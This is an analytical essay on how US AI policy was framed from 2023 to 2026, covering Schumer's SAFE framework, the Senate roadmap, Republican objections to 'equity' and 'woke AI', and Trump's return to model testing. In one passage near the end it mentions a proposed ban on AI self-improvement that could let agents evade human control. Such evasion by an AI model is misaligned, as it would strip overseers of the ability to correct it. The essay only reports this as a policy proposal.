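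Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract ordinary people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

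Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. On a five-point scale, existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential disasters by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

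In the second experiment, however, people who saw existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The larger third experiment found no such drop; its estimate was an increase of 0.11 points. Its participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

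This is good evidence against a large effect on individual opinion, but reading five headlines is different from hearing such warnings for years. Senators' time and foundations' budgets may also be more limited than survey respondents' capacity for concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the finding about individuals but treats the effects on institutions, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

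### Schumer puts innovation first

Schumer gave his speech on June 21, 2023, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a bipartisan national security think tank in Washington. The published text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, calls innovation the "north star" of AI policy. He argued that innovation needed guardrails because people who thought AI was unsafe would slow or stop its development.

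"SAFE" stood for four goals:

- **Security** meant keeping AI out of the hands of foreign adversaries and domestic groups that would use it for extortion or political upheaval. Schumer also used the word for job security. AI threatened low-paid workers first, he said, many of them from communities of color, and would then reach truck drivers, programmers and lawyers.
- **Accountability** covered companies that track children, exploit people with addictions, encourage racial bias in hiring, or use artists' work without credit or payment.
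- **Foundations** meant democracy. Schumer worried about fabricated videos of candidates in the 2024 elections, and about the Chinese Communist Party setting the world's rules for AI.
- **Explainability** meant that users could find out in simple terms why a system gave a particular answer. Schumer called this perhaps the most important issue, but he didn't want to force companies to reveal their algorithms.

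Schumer used "security" for both weapons and jobs, which let him address defense specialists and labor unions under the same heading. But the two problems have little in common, and policies that address one don't address the other. Export controls, for example, do nothing for a truck driver who loses work to software.

Unlike Harris, Schumer came close to naming loss of control. His opening list of dangers included job losses, misinformation, new weapons and "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether". He also promised a forum on "guarding against doomsday scenarios". But he didn't explain how people might become unable to manage AI, and none of his four goals directly addressed that risk.

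Harris and Schumer needed different things from their audiences. Harris wanted other governments to adopt American policies, and she had recently built support among groups focused on present harms. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* from July 2023 lists leaders of unions and of groups for consumers, civil rights, older people and people with disabilities. Schumer needed Republican votes, because Republicans controlled the House and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. He said AI had to stay outside "the typical partisan fights of Congress" and formed a working group with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds. The four senators could agree on promoting American innovation and competing with China, but they probably would not have found the same common ground in Harris's emphasis on equity.

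### The Insight Forums

Schumer thought ordinary hearings, in which each senator asks questions for five minutes, were too slow for AI. He proposed "AI Insight Forums", where experts who disagreed would sit around a table while senators listened. When the host asked how long legislation would take, Schumer answered "months", according to the CSIS (2023) transcript.

The senators held nine forums between September and December 2023, with more than 150 participants. The first drew the most attention. Ryan-Mosely, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, observed that its guest list heavily favored technology executives. Of the 31 people on the published list, 16 were current or former leaders and staff of technology companies, including Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Six more came from unions and civil rights groups.

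The "doomsday" forum met on December 6 under the longer title "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" (Haven, 2023, *Written Statement of Janet Haven*). Guests included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned about extinction for years. Skeptics such as the investor Martin Casado and the policy analyst Hodan Omaar also attended. Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims.

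The senators' summary reports wide disagreement about catastrophic and existential risk. Participants mostly agreed that managing the risks would take more research and collaboration. Several argued that work on existing harms would build the institutions needed to address longer-term harms, which is a better argument for addressing the "full spectrum" of risks than any Harris gave in London. For example, an agency that learns to test hiring software gains auditors and procedures, though it would still need quite different experts to test whether an AI system could help someone make bioweapons.

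### The roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its 31-page roadmap on May 15, 2024, almost eleven months after Schumer's speech. The roadmap's first and longest set of recommendations is about supporting innovation. The senators wanted non-defense spending on AI to reach at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible", a figure from a national commission on AI and security. All participants in the second forum had endorsed the commission's path of $8 billion in 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026.

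To address large-scale dangers, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed industry standards. They asked committees to consider a "risk regime" based on what AI systems can do. If tests could not measure capabilities directly, committees could look for substitutes, as Biden's order had done with computing power. The senators also asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when to require testing before release, but did not propose such a requirement themselves.

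The senators discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, in their chapter on national security. They asked committees to define AGI better, estimate its likelihood and dangers, and then develop a policy. They also suggested working out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons information. Classification would be a drastic step for a commercial product, and it would mainly address who possesses the system, since keeping a model secret doesn't ensure that its owners can control it.

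The senators were most cautious about bias. They acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", a legal term for policies that hurt one group more than others, intentionally or not. They said committees should explore how AI affects parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". Harris had called face recognition biased without qualification. The senators also said that civil rights laws must apply to AI and that regulators should have the information to enforce them. Still, their wording on bias reads like a compromise with the two Republicans.

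Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the process, had warned that fear of future harms could distract from what Congress could already do. She was also disappointed by Schumer's apparent interest in AI audits, which she thought would leave underfunded outsiders to police very rich companies. After the roadmap came out, her institute and other civil society groups published a "shadow report" calling for enforceable protections in areas such as privacy, discrimination and workers' rights.

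The roadmap contained few firm demands, as critics said, but fear of catastrophe doesn't seem to be the reason. The senators were as tentative about AGI and pre-release testing as about bias, and they were most specific about spending. They were also firmer on some present harms than on any large-scale danger. They supported a "strong comprehensive" privacy law and asked for legislation to ensure that protections against child sexual abuse material covered AI-generated images.

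The senators had a procedural reason for leaving the details to Senate committees, which write most legislation. AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee", and the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group saw its job as helping the committees. Schumer had said from the start that they would remain the "key drivers". Committee members also knew more than the four senators about areas such as banking and health care. But the roadmap set no deadlines for the committees and came out less than six months before an election. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when its term ended in January 2025.

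## Did this framing make AI safety a Democratic cause?

For about two years, this framing partly made AI safety a Democratic cause in the view of Republican leaders in Washington, though equity language was only one of their objections. Large majorities of Republican voters kept supporting safety rules, and by 2026 the Trump administration was promoting government tests of AI models before release.

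### The Republican case

In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The party would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump had already promised repeal at a rally in late 2023, where he also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (Defense One, 2024).

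The platform doesn't identify the radical ideas. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, was more specific at the end of July, when the committee took up a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he complained that NIST's guidance on generative AI listed misinformation, environmental impacts and "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the risks. He said the bill would write a "radical AI Safety Institute" into law.

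The committee rejected several Cruz amendments that would have weakened the order. It accepted one that would have the White House science office tell agencies to keep certain ideas out of their AI policies, such as that one race or sex is inherently superior or that the United States is fundamentally racist. It then approved the bill by voice vote. Three Republicans, Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, were among the bill's sponsors.

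Cruz made a fuller argument on September 13 in a letter to RAND, a research organization that had helped draft the order. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the letter. Cruz began with social media, where he said the administration had pressed companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. He then turned to Harris, whom he called the "AI Czar". She had defined AI risk to include threats to institutions and vulnerable groups as well as to humanity, and had told reporters at Bletchley Park that disinformation was one of the greatest threats to democracy. Cruz reasoned that if safety includes all that, a government that sets AI safety standards is deciding what people can see and share. He called the results "woke AI 'safety' standards".

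Cruz's use of Harris's definition of "safety" is the best evidence that the Democratic framing gave Republicans material for criticism. In London, Harris had broadened the word to bring present harms into a discussion of extinction. Cruz quoted her definition to argue that the word was a cover for censorship.

Cruz's letter is a poor reading of the order, though. He wrote that officials could monitor every company developing or even considering an AI model, but the reporting duty covered only dual-use foundation models and had little to do with speech. His opening phrase about a "widespread censorship campaign" comes from the dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The Supreme Court's majority ruled in that case that the plaintiffs, who were suing over social media, had no standing.

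Cruz also criticized section 4, which contained the reporting duty, rather than section 7 on civil rights, and his objections did not depend on the word "equity". He noted that RAND's president was a trustee of Anthropic and that Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, had given RAND $16 million for work on AI risk. He thought the order would protect established AI companies from competition.

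*Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, a conservative critique published in The Federalist that April, had already combined the two complaints. It claimed that effective altruists who feared extinction were bringing together a coalition of "leftist issues groups" inside the administration, and that the result was political censorship of the kind found in Google's Gemini. This account put Gebru on the same side as the effective altruists, though she considered talk of extinction a diversion.

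House Republicans joined in after the election. In December 2024, the Judiciary Committee staff report *Censorship's Next Frontier* accused the federal government of trying to control AI to suppress free speech.

### How Democrats answered

Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on both the Blueprint and the order, responded to the platform by telling TIME that Trump's message on AI was "You're on your own", because repeal would end protections against biased decisions. He also said that if the Trump campaign considered the order's national security safeguards "radical liberal ideas", every American should be concerned.

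The second reply was more likely to persuade a Republican because it pointed to a part of the order with no obvious ideological content. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, similarly stressed that the Safety Institute's standards would be voluntary. But Democrats were campaigning too. After the Republican convention, Fields-Meyer and Alondra Nelson published an essay whose title, *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency*, presented Trump's return as an AI danger in itself (Nelson and Fields-Meyer, 2024).

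### What Trump removed and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 and signed a replacement three days later. In it, he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The revocation also ended companies' duty to report safety tests, and Trump did not replace that requirement.

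More of the rules for the government's own AI survived. Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise them, and in April 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-25-21. It merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems into a single "high-impact" category but kept impact assessments, testing before use and a way for people to appeal. Some of the Blueprint's practical advice therefore remained policy under a president who had campaigned against radical left-wing ideas in AI.

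The AI Safety Institute also survived, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes his complaint that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security".

Trump took on equity most directly in July 2025, with an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required agencies to buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In an action plan released the same day, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025), which is hostile to the orders, reports that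 Trump described Biden's approach as "toxic" DEI ideology and said developers "immediately knew that was the end" of their work.

Some free-market analysts were uneasy too. The R Street Institute, a think tank that liked the action plan, warned that a later administration could redefine "bias" to suit itself. It also pointed out that the words "misinformation" and "climate change" don't appear in NIST's framework, though the document Cruz had attacked was a companion to it. R Street worried more about state laws, such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which it said drew on the Blueprint.

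The same action plan directed CAISI to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, including the risk that they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. So the administration dropped the demand for companies' test results but kept a body that could do some of the testing.

### Model testing returns in 2026

Trump officials had been scornful of catastrophic risk. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex".

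The Trump administration changed course in May 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws well enough to alarm security officials. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and CAISI said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, as wanting models released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". That went further than Biden's order, which only imposed reporting requirements on companies.

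In June the government took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) used the episode to argue for options between inaction and a shutdown. Trump also signed an order that month for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

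Goldman observes that officials justified the new evaluations by citing immediate security risks rather than AI ethics and existential danger, which she describes as a strong focus of the Biden administration. Her description is fair about ethics, but Biden's order did not mention extinction, and its reporting requirement largely concerned the weapons and cyberattacks that worried Trump's officials in 2026. The bigger change in vocabulary was the disappearance of the word "equity".

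### Was it the equity language?

If equity language caused the split, Republicans should have attacked the equity provisions and accepted the rest once those were gone. The 2026 evaluations fit this well. So does Cruz's dislike of the term "algorithmic discrimination". In a letter excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he called it "an alarmist phrase" meant to justify policing AI. After becoming chairman, he investigated what his office called a "woke AI nonprofit" for promoting state laws similar to Biden's policies (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*). The two Republicans who co-wrote the Senate roadmap, Young and Mike Rounds, also signed on to much more cautious language on bias than Harris had used.

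Some evidence counts against the idea that the civil rights framing made AI safety a Democratic cause. In January 2025, Trump could have revoked only section 7 of Biden's executive order, which covered equity and civil rights, and kept the reporting requirement for AI developers, but he revoked both. Vance and Sacks ridiculed fears of catastrophe, which had little to do with civil rights. Senators Blackburn and Wicker, both firmly conservative, sponsored the bill for a Safety Institute even though its assigned tasks included guidance on algorithmic discrimination, and they could easily have declined if they had found that wording intolerable.

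### Was it Biden's name on the policy?

An executive order needs no votes from the other party, so the other party has no stake in defending it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a version of this objection in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, blaming Biden for trying to "go at it alone" and make AI law "by executive decree". The Republican platform named Biden personally. But Republicans who had helped write the roadmap and the Safety Institute bill were happy to promote them.

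In December 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed his own "AI Bill of Rights", with parental controls on chatbots and limits on insurers' use of AI to deny claims. Evidently a Republican could reuse the Blueprint's title and its focus on people harmed by automated decisions when the policy was his own. But DeSantis presented it as protection for families and consumers rather than as equity, so we can't tell from his example whether Biden's name or Biden's vocabulary had been the obstacle.

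In 2026 Trump's officials returned to testing, adopting under their own name something they had condemned under Biden's. This would be even better support if only the president had changed, but AI had changed too. In 2023 Biden's aides were asking for reports about what future models might do, whereas Trump's aides had a model that could already break into software. Some of them would probably have changed their minds regardless of whose name was on the policy.

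Biden's ownership of the issue also doesn't explain why Cruz opposed the bipartisan Safety Institute bill. Nor does it explain why Trump officials, as Platformer describes, pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon safety and transparency bills that Biden had nothing to do with.

### Was it regulation itself?

Opposition to regulation easily explains those cases, as well as the technology lobby's response. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed the prospect of repeal, and the investor Ben Horowitz promised to oppose candidates who threatened America's technological future. He objected to limits on "math, FLOPs and R&D", a reference to the order's computing threshold.

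The claim that this framing made AI safety a Democratic cause fits the Republican Party as a whole poorly. In 2025 Cruz and the White House backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the revolt that followed. Senator Josh Hawley, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and the broadcaster Steve Bannon fought the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors signed a letter against it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

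That count exaggerates the unity, because by then everyone knew the moratorium had lost. Hours earlier, Blackburn had been negotiating a five-year version with Cruz, and the House had already passed the original version. Many opponents of the moratorium were thinking about children or states' rights rather than bioweapons. Still, people who opposed all regulation would not have acted this way, nor would they have written the "woke AI" order, which adds conditions for companies that sell to the government, or taken two commercial models offline.

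The three explanations seem to describe different Republicans. Cruz, Sacks and their allies in the technology industry disliked AI regulation under either president. Others in the party had little reason to defend an order that Biden had signed alone, and both groups could use equity as a familiar line of attack. This judgment is based on the sequence of events, and someone who gave more weight to the phrase "engineered social agendas" in the January 2025 order could reasonably rank equity higher.

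### What voters thought

Polls show a much smaller split among the public. In late June 2024, just before Republicans adopted their platform, the AI Policy Institute asked Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach. The institute favors stronger safeguards, and few people will say they are against being careful, so the lack of a gap between the parties is more informative than the high level of support.

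In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Pew's survey of 5,023 adults that June found no real difference in worry between the parties, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

The parties differed more on whom they trusted to regulate AI. In another Pew survey of about 3,600 adults in spring 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Trump had just returned to office, which probably explains much of the gap. None of these pollsters attached Biden's or Trump's name to an otherwise identical policy and compared the answers, which would have measured how much a president's name matters.

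Support for safety rules is also different from distrust of AI companies. Bannon objected to leaving "tech bros" unregulated for a decade. Cruz distrusted the big AI companies too, but concluded that safety rules would entrench them. At the end of 2025, the liberal columnist Michelle Goldberg was surprised to agree with the right-wing commentator Matt Walsh that AI was leading to a dystopia (Goldberg (2025), in *Which party will lead the fight to rein in AI?*). A poll that asked only about trust in AI companies could put all four on the same side.

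### How Democrats talk about AI now

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and AI immediately became an issue in their leadership race. Senator Chris Van Hollen is challenging Schumer for majority leader. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reports that Van Hollen wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, liability for developers, and a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control. He also talks about jobs, privacy, and families paying higher electric bills for data centers owned by "the biggest and richest corporations on the planet". He says the American people should decide how AI develops, rather than "a small handful of tech leaders".

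Van Hollen's plan combines different concerns from Biden's order, and a Republican populist could repeat most of it. The order mentioned loss of control at the end of a legal definition, while the plan addresses it with a proposed ban. Van Hollen still discusses harms to ordinary people, but he describes them in terms of wages, bills and corporate power, and Giella's account of his plan mentions neither equity nor algorithmic discrimination.

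Schumer has changed less. In September he requested a classified briefing for all senators on model testing, technology transfers to China and AI-enabled cyberattacks (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026)). His spokesperson told Giella that Senate Democrats were preparing legislation to protect workers, consumers and national security without giving up the country's lead in innovation. Those goals would have fitted easily into his 2023 speech. Harris has been out of office since January 2025, so Congress will write the party's next AI bills without her.

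Other Democrats are describing AI risks as catastrophic. The party's senior member on the Senate Commerce Committee has proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, and a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Any such bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto threat as a chance to get lighter rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

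Binding rules have some support outside the Democratic Party. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and asked for mandatory standards (ARI (2026)). The signers included the progressive consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, had tried something similar in May with Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House. In a *New York Times* essay, excerpted in FAI's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), they argued that AI posed "immediate risks to national security" and that both parties could support a plan to deal with them. They asked for tighter controls on chip exports, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), and for Congress to require independent audits of AI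 developers' safety claims. In Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a critic on the right dismissed the appeal as regulatory capture for Anthropic's benefit, much as Cruz had dismissed RAND's work on Biden's order.
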